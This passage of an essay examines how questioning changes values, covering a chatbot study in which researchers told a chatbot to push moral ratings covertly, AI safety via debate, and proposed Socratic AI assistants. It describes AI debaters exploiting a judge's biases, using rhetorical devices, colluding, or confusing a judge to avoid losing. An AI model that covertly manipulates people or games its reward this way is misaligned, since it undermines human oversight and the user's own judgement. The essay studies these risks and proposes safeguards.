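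A rating given straight after an experiment may not reflect a lasting value. Russo and colleagues point out that an event can bring a value to mind and make it seem important for a while, even to someone who usually cares little about it. Waddell's students may be an example, since he would have reported a success if he had tested them only on the day.

Psychologists have also had trouble repeating a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who chose to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than students who had to write it. Rokeach had deliberately avoided this method, so the failure is not direct evidence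 against his results, but it is a reason not to rely on the general theory to make up for missing follow-ups.

Confronting people with a conflict can therefore change their values, sometimes for more than a year. The best evidence comes from one university at one time, where an experimenter explained the conflict in unflattering terms. There is much weaker evidence that people change when they work out the conflict for themselves, which is the case that matters most for value clarification.

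### A chatbot that asks the questions

Unlike the fixed argument that Rokeach's students heard, a chatbot can respond to each answer, as Socrates does. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight mildly immoral actions from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

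After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the action and tried to make them more lenient if they had given more than 5, or stricter if they had given less. If they had given exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

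The researchers had instructed the persuasive chatbot to seem neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. It first asked people to explain their rating. It then raised new considerations, mainly through questions and comparisons, and ended each turn with another question. To make someone stricter, it might ask about lasting harm or the duties of a job, and to make someone more lenient, about the pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether he could put things right.

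People rated the same actions immediately after each conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later. Their average ratings were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot discussed something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

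The chatbot moved people by about one and a quarter points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less, and less consistently.

People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, even when nobody tries to influence them. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the undiscussed actions first rated above 5 and below 5. Neither set of ratings changed significantly during the five minutes, so drift probably does not explain the immediate effect.

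The two-week result is less certain. Over the two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed actions fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, so people would probably have become somewhat more lenient without the chatbot.

The comparison with conversations about cats and dogs also cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of reflection. Someone who thinks about a nepotistic manager for five minutes may moderate his opinion whoever he is talking to, or even if he is alone. Separating the two would require a group that discussed the same action with a chatbot that did not push them in any direction.

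Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot even when they know it is trying to persuade them.

The experiment also does not show that people changed their minds because they were asked questions. The chatbot could state common-sense principles as well, and no group heard the same considerations as plain assertions. Teng and colleagues mention other research in which people believed conspiracy theories less after GPT-4 argued with them, so arguing can change minds too. But those conversations were about different subjects, so they do not show whether questions would have worked better or worse.

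Whether the chatbot manipulated people depends partly on what counts as its means of influence. People could inspect each consideration it raised and accept or reject it, and the pressure on a wrongdoer is a good thing to consider. But they could not inspect the rule the chatbot used to choose which considerations to raise. It would have offered excuses for the manager to someone who rated him 6, and reasons to condemn him to someone who rated him 4. Someone who wanted to help these two people find out what they valued would have asked each of them about both the excuses and the reasons to condemn him.

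### Whether the questioner can choose the direction

Waddell and Grube found that an experimenter could not push some people in the direction he wanted. More recent work suggests that the questioner has more choice of direction than they implied. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used self-confrontation on four groups of values that form two opposed pairs. Values that concern other people's welfare, such as equality and helpfulness, oppose those that serve oneself, such as wealth and ambition. Values such as creativity and curiosity oppose those that protect the existing order, such as family security.

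Maio and colleagues predicted that if they led people to raise the importance of some values in one group of values, people would also raise others in that group that nobody had mentioned, lower the opposed values, and leave the other pair of groups unchanged. They found this pattern. So a questioner can apparently do more than make people kinder or more egalitarian, and may also change values that never come up in the conversation. If someone persuaded the father who would disown his son to value freedom more, the father might also come to care less about obedience without asking himself whether he should.

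The chatbot in Hong Kong likewise moved people in both directions, but Teng and colleagues never used it to make a harsh judgement harsher or a lenient one more lenient. They also chose the actions because people rated them near the middle of the scale. Most people can see something on both sides of such cases, and a questioner can easily bring out whichever side they have neglected. A questioner would probably have much more trouble persuading them that it is fine to torture a child.

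So the questioner seems to have some influence over which way a person's values shift, especially when those values are vague or conflicting. Those are also the cases in which people have the most to gain from questioning. Laches, for example, might have come to admire the unskilled diver more or less depending on what Socrates asked him next.

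## What the dialogues suggest for AI debaters questioning a human judge

The chatbot in Hong Kong changed people's moral ratings because researchers had told it which way to push them. An AI system might learn to push people without being told to, if its developers rewarded it whenever people agreed with it. AI debate rewards a system this way, but it also rewards an opponent for objecting.

### The debate game

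Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, were looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for high ratings. This fails when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so they proposed a game:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
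2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have thought of all this, but can follow each step. The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

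In the mathematical argument for debate, a computer program that can make only quick checks takes the place of the human judge. By checking single answers, the program can supervise problems whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them. If two perfect players argue in front of it for enough turns, it can supervise every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes finding the best move in a board game of limited length. The program has to follow only one line of argument, because a player who could have won by another line would have chosen it. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

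Somebody can look up the right answer to a question about a digit. Irving and colleagues admitted that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where people might not let an argument move them away from a mistaken moral sentiment. They called for experiments on moral questions with biased judges. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

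Such an experiment needs a way to tell which answers are biased. Researchers can detect bias if someone recommends a longer sentence for the same crime when the defendant's name changes. Detecting it is much harder for the question Socrates and Polus disagree about, because researchers would first have to decide which of them was right.

### Where debate research stands in 2026

Most experiments have used factual questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI model raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI expert argued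 for one answer. Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit as judges, and some became less accurate.

So debate helped people, but they were still wrong about two times in five. Carro and colleagues describe the earlier results as mixed too. Debate had helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat asking the judges without a debate. Two studies from 2026 used debate to train models. One found that the training made models less likely to game their reward, and the other found that debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four supervision games and found that debate did best at a given gap in strength between the supervisor and the system it supervised, but that success in all four fell as the supervised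 system grew stronger.

Facts alone do not settle every question people will want AI systems to answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to check the results. If a government asks which of two transport policies is better, the answer depends partly on what people value. A debater that does not know the judge's values has to guess which considerations will matter to her, so it would be useful for the debater to ask about her values.

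Debaters who question the judge would reverse the usual roles. In existing studies, the judge usually asks the questions, if anyone does. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges facing a single expert could question it. The researchers recorded what judges believed beforehand but did not tell the debaters. Debaters who question the judge learn what she believes and can choose their next questions accordingly.

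Socrates could say that winning by a trick would teach him nothing, but a debater in training is rewarded according to the verdict, so training strengthens whatever kind of questioning wins verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on supervising AI. Debaters that question the judge may learn to lead the judge into contradictions that help them win.

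### A single Socratic assistant

Philosophers have already proposed AI systems that question people about their values, though with one questioner and no contest. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed an assistant that questions the user's answer to a moral problem and leaves the final decision to the user. It checks the facts, asks what unclear words mean, looks for errors of logic, describes the main positions in ethics, and warns users when they are too tired or hungry to think well. Lara and Deckers rejected machines that would make moral decisions for people. They also rejected advisers that take a person's values as given and work out what to do, because the person would learn little and have no reason to question those values.

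Lara (2021) developed the design in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* and named it SocrAI. Lara claims SocrAI can be neutral about substantive values, such as whether equality matters more than liberty, because it enforces only rules of good reasoning. SocrAI would not look human or imitate emotions, since users might otherwise become attached to it. Users could pause the dialogue at any time to ask where its information came from.

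Rules of reasoning are probably not enough to make a questioner neutral. Lara and Deckers imagine a user who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness, and demands another out of respect for a person, whatever the consequences. They want an AI assistant to ask him for a further principle that makes these judgements coherent. But many thoughtful people believe that happiness and respect are separate values and that no higher principle ranks them. Asking them for one favours moral theories with a single principle, much as Socrates did when he demanded a single feature shared by all courageous people.

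They would also have the assistant tell the user when his judgement departs widely from common sense. This warning may save him from a foolish conclusion, but an assistant in ancient Athens would have given the same warning to anyone who opposed slavery.

Even an assistant that enforced only consistency would have to decide which inconsistencies to raise and in what order. Lara sees no problem if SocrAI learns that it is better to follow a user's argument to the end, with its inaccuracies, than to point them out straight away. Socrates did something similar to Hippias, who granted point after point about runners and archers until he faced a conclusion he thought terrible. SocrAI's users could ask for the source of a fact, but they would also need to ask why it chose a particular question.

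Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to neutrality for a different reason. They think a neutral Socrates would be too bland to be useful, because the real one had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, who would argue with the user and with one another. The user would remain in charge as the editor of the conversation. They accept that the conversation may end in aporia.

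Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design by distinguishing authority from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. They think Socratic advisers work in the second way, so what people learn does not depend on whether the adviser is sincere or knows anything. This is true of Meno's slave when he learns about the diagonal. But the questioner still chooses what the person looks at. Hippias saw for himself that each of his answers about runners was right, and was still misled about good and bad men.

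Researchers have only begun to test these proposals with actual language models. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) complain that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow. They built a test of moral reasoning and found that the open models they tried had persistent trouble with abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation rather than deducing a conclusion from premises.

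Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave five language models four personas, one of them Socratic, and presented each with six moral dilemmas. Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, value neutrality and willingness to challenge. The Socratic persona had the highest average, 5.95, but scored poorly on recognising emotion. After a penalty for uneven scores, it fell to third, behind a wise all-rounder and a comforting "guardian angel". The user's side of each conversation was scripted, so the scores do not show whether a real person would have come to understand her values better.

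Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, worries that AI advisers have ethical assumptions that neither developers nor users notice, and cites evidence that recent versions of ChatGPT answer moral dilemmas in a mostly utilitarian way. Richter also fears that AI advisers will agree with users too readily to provide the resistance that critical judgement needs. An opposing debater that gains by objecting would provide some of that resistance, and could expose hidden assumptions it did not share.

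### Two debaters and three values

Suppose a country is considering a rule that would make drivers over 75 retake the driving test every three years. Debater 1 argues for the rule and Debater 2 argues against it. They and the judge all accept that retesting drivers over 75 would save dozens of lives a year, and that retesting younger drivers would save hardly any. The judge holds three values that bear on the question:

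- *Safety*: The state should retest any group of drivers if this would save dozens of lives a year.
- *Liberty*: The state should not make any group of drivers retake a test if this would save hardly any lives.
- *Equality*: The state should apply the same testing rules to adults of every age.

She has never compared these values, and given the facts she cannot consistently hold all three.

Debater 1 asks the judge whether the state should retest a group of drivers when dozens of lives are at stake, and she says yes. It then asks whether the state should put people through a test that would save hardly anybody, and she says no. Debater 1 concludes that the state should retest drivers over 75 but not younger drivers, and so should not apply the same rules to every age. The argument is valid. If the judge now gives up *Equality*, she will vote for the rule.

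Debater 2 begins with a healthy woman of 76 and her son of 50. It asks whether the law should make the mother take a test that her son does not have to take, and the judge says no. It then asks whether the state should retest people of the son's age, which would save hardly any lives, and the judge says no again. Debater 2 concludes that the state should retest neither of them, even though retesting people of the mother's age would save dozens of lives. This argument is valid too. If the judge gives up *Safety* as she first stated it, she will vote against the rule.

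| She keeps | She gives up | Her verdict on the rule | Who argues for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* and *Liberty* | *Equality* | Adopt it | Debater 1 |
| *Equality* and *Liberty* | *Safety* | Reject it and retest nobody | Debater 2 |
| *Safety* and *Equality* | *Liberty* | Reject it and retest everybody | Nobody |

If only Debater 1 had questioned her, she could easily have thought her values required the rule, as Polus thought his answers committed him to Socrates' conclusion. Debater 2 shows her that they do not, because she can also restore consistency by giving up *Safety*. If Debater 1 claims that she must give up *Equality*, that claim is false. Debate ought to be good at exposing this kind of falsehood, since Debater 2 has a strong incentive to point it out.

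The table also has a row that neither debater mentioned. Debater 2 could have argued for retesting everybody, which would also defeat the rule, but it might have expected her to dislike the idea. So having two debaters does not guarantee that she sees every way out. Once she has seen two, though, she may think to ask what would happen if she gave up *Liberty*. She could also qualify a value instead of dropping it, for instance by accepting different rules for different ages when many lives depend on it.

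Debater 2 has not given her a reason to prefer one way out to another. Both arguments are valid and use the same facts. Even if lies are harder to defend than to refute, that gives neither debater an advantage here, because neither has to lie. If she gives up whichever value the last speaker attacked, the order of speaking will decide the country's policy. Irving and colleagues say that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, and they suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. Here such swings would suggest that she has not yet decided which value matters more to her.

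Further questions might help her decide. Debater 1 could ask whether she minds that pensioners travel free on buses. If she does not, different treatment by age cannot in itself be what bothers her. Debater 2 could reply that a free ticket does not insult anybody, whereas a compulsory test treats careful old people as a danger. She might realise that she had been objecting to the insult, and that she would accept the rule if it came with a courteous explanation and a free lesson. Her values would then have been clarified by her reactions to particular cases, which the contradiction only gave her a reason to examine. The debaters would also choose those cases, and each would look for ones that helped its side.

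The judge may also be much surer of *Safety* and *Liberty* than of *Equality*, which would be some reason to give up *Equality*. Neither debater can be relied on to reveal this, because the answer will help one and hurt the other. Before the questioning starts, somebody neutral could ask how confident she is in each value.

### When rhetoric moves the judge

Debaters can also win by presenting their case well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both using only facts from the story.

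There were 68 versions of these debates. Four were plain, and in the other 64 one side used one of four rhetorical devices: anchoring the judge on information she had heard early, speaking longer, using fallacious arguments, or using jargon. Each person read one debate and said who was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right.

The devices shifted judgements by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a case that would otherwise divide judges evenly, that side would win about 59 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the devices to the side accusing the culprit as often as to the side accusing the innocent suspect, so this advantage was unrelated to the truth. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

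Recognising a device may offer some protection. Of the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one, 48 per cent chose that side, compared with 63 per cent of the others. But the researchers asked about this only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

A study of detective stories may not tell us much about debates over values. A mystery has a solution, and the evidence in the story counts against a false accusation, however eloquent it is. A judge who gave up *Equality* because of a well-chosen phrase would have no similar evidence to correct the mistake. But it may also be harder to change people's minds about values they have held for years than about the guilt of a fictional thief.

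Nobody questioned the judges either, and the devices were the same for every reader. A debater that asked questions could find out which words moved a particular judge and use them again. Liu and colleagues suggest that personalised arguments would give more opportunity for manipulation.

The way the researchers selected the debates probably made the effect on people larger. They took the devices from earlier research on bias, then showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version.

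The opponents also had no chance to respond to the devices, because the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the device and left the other side's unchanged. Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose misleading statements, which they propose instructing the judge to punish. An opponent that could point out the padding might have removed some of the 8.6 points, or might have started padding too.

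Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. They call this a substantial effect of speaking order. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done better on the first pair only because those mysteries were easier.

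### Safeguards, and how each could fail

Plato's dialogues suggest several rules that might protect a judge when AI debaters question her about her values. The rules are inferred from conversations Plato wrote, not from experiments with AI, and there is reason to expect each of them to fail sometimes.

The judge should be able to withdraw any premise at any time. Socrates offered Polus this right, but Polus did not use it, and Vlastos noticed that answerers never take back a premise to save a thesis. Mentioning the right in the instructions would therefore not be enough. After each refutation, a neutral program could list everything the judge had granted, in random order, and ask which statement she would now give up. The driving judge would then see *Safety* and *Liberty* beside *Equality*, not just the value Debater 1 had attacked.

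A judge who can always withdraw a premise can avoid learning anything, because each time an argument threatens a prejudice, she can drop another statement she cares about less. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and letting the judge withdraw any premise would make that easier. A record of her withdrawals would help. It would show, for example, if she gave up the premise *Liberty* to save one opinion and then appealed to it to defend the next, and she would need to explain the inconsistency.

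She should also answer in private, or at least without an audience that knows her. Gorgias probably promised to teach justice because possible pupils were listening, and Callicles kept to his theory partly because he had defended it in public. Privacy would remove these pressures, but it would also remove bystanders who might notice a trick, as Socrates did when the two brothers confused Cleinias. Researchers could publish the exchange later without her name, but that would be too late to help her, and other debaters could study the transcripts to learn what works on judges. Even in private, some people may be embarrassed to contradict themselves in front of the two AI systems.

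Both debaters should question the judge, with equal time. The driving example shows why, and Hippias also needed a second questioner, since nobody asked him about a doctor who poisons his patients on purpose. But the brothers in the *Euthydemus* took turns questioning Cleinias, and they refuted him whichever answer he gave. A second questioner protects the judge only if it is rewarded for showing where the first one misled her. Even then, both may miss the same things. If developers trained a system by having it debate a copy of itself, the two debaters would have the same assumptions, and if these were mostly utilitarian, neither might mention a value that utilitarians reject.

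Which debater questions the judge first may also affect the result. Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice with the order reversed, though the judge would have to read twice as much. If the questions were about her own values, she would also remember in the second debate what she had said in the first. Using different judges for the two orders would avoid this, but they might have different values, so researchers would need many judges to separate the effect of order from ordinary disagreement.

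A delay before the verdict would give the judge time to recover from embarrassment and find the premise she should have refused. Hippias knew the argument was flawed but could not find the flaw while Socrates was waiting for an answer. The next day, the judge could go through the statements again, with the questions in a different order and no debater present. If her verdict changed, she would know it had depended on the conversation.

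Even if the judge's verdict stayed the same after a delay, she could not be sure that it was her own. The people whom the Hong Kong chatbot had influenced gave similar ratings two weeks later. Delay also exposes her to other pressures, as when Alcibiades left Socrates and gave in to his love of popularity. It also takes up human time, which Irving and colleagues expect to be so scarce that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. Such a model would not reconsider overnight, and if it were trained on hasty verdicts, it would learn to predict those.

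Finally, the judge should be free to end in aporia. In the driving example, she may not yet know which value to give up. If the rules force her to name a winner, she will have to pretend to have a preference, and training will use that preference as if it were real. Irving and colleagues already want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. A debater could likewise argue that the judge's values do not settle the question, and its opponent could try to show that they do.

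Permitting aporia gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to seek it. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and an undecided judge 0 for both sides. A debater with a 30 per cent chance of winning expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it would do better by confusing the judge until she gave up. Developers could penalise both debaters for an undecided result, but then both would have a reason to push her towards a verdict even when she had good grounds for doubt. Irving and colleagues want one side's gain to be the other's loss because debaters that share an interest may collude.

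A judge who stays undecided can also determine policy without meaning to. While she hesitates, drivers over 75 go untested, which is what Debater 2 wanted. Someone would have to decide beforehand what happens if she reaches no verdict, and that choice depends on how they weigh the lives at risk against the burden on careful drivers.
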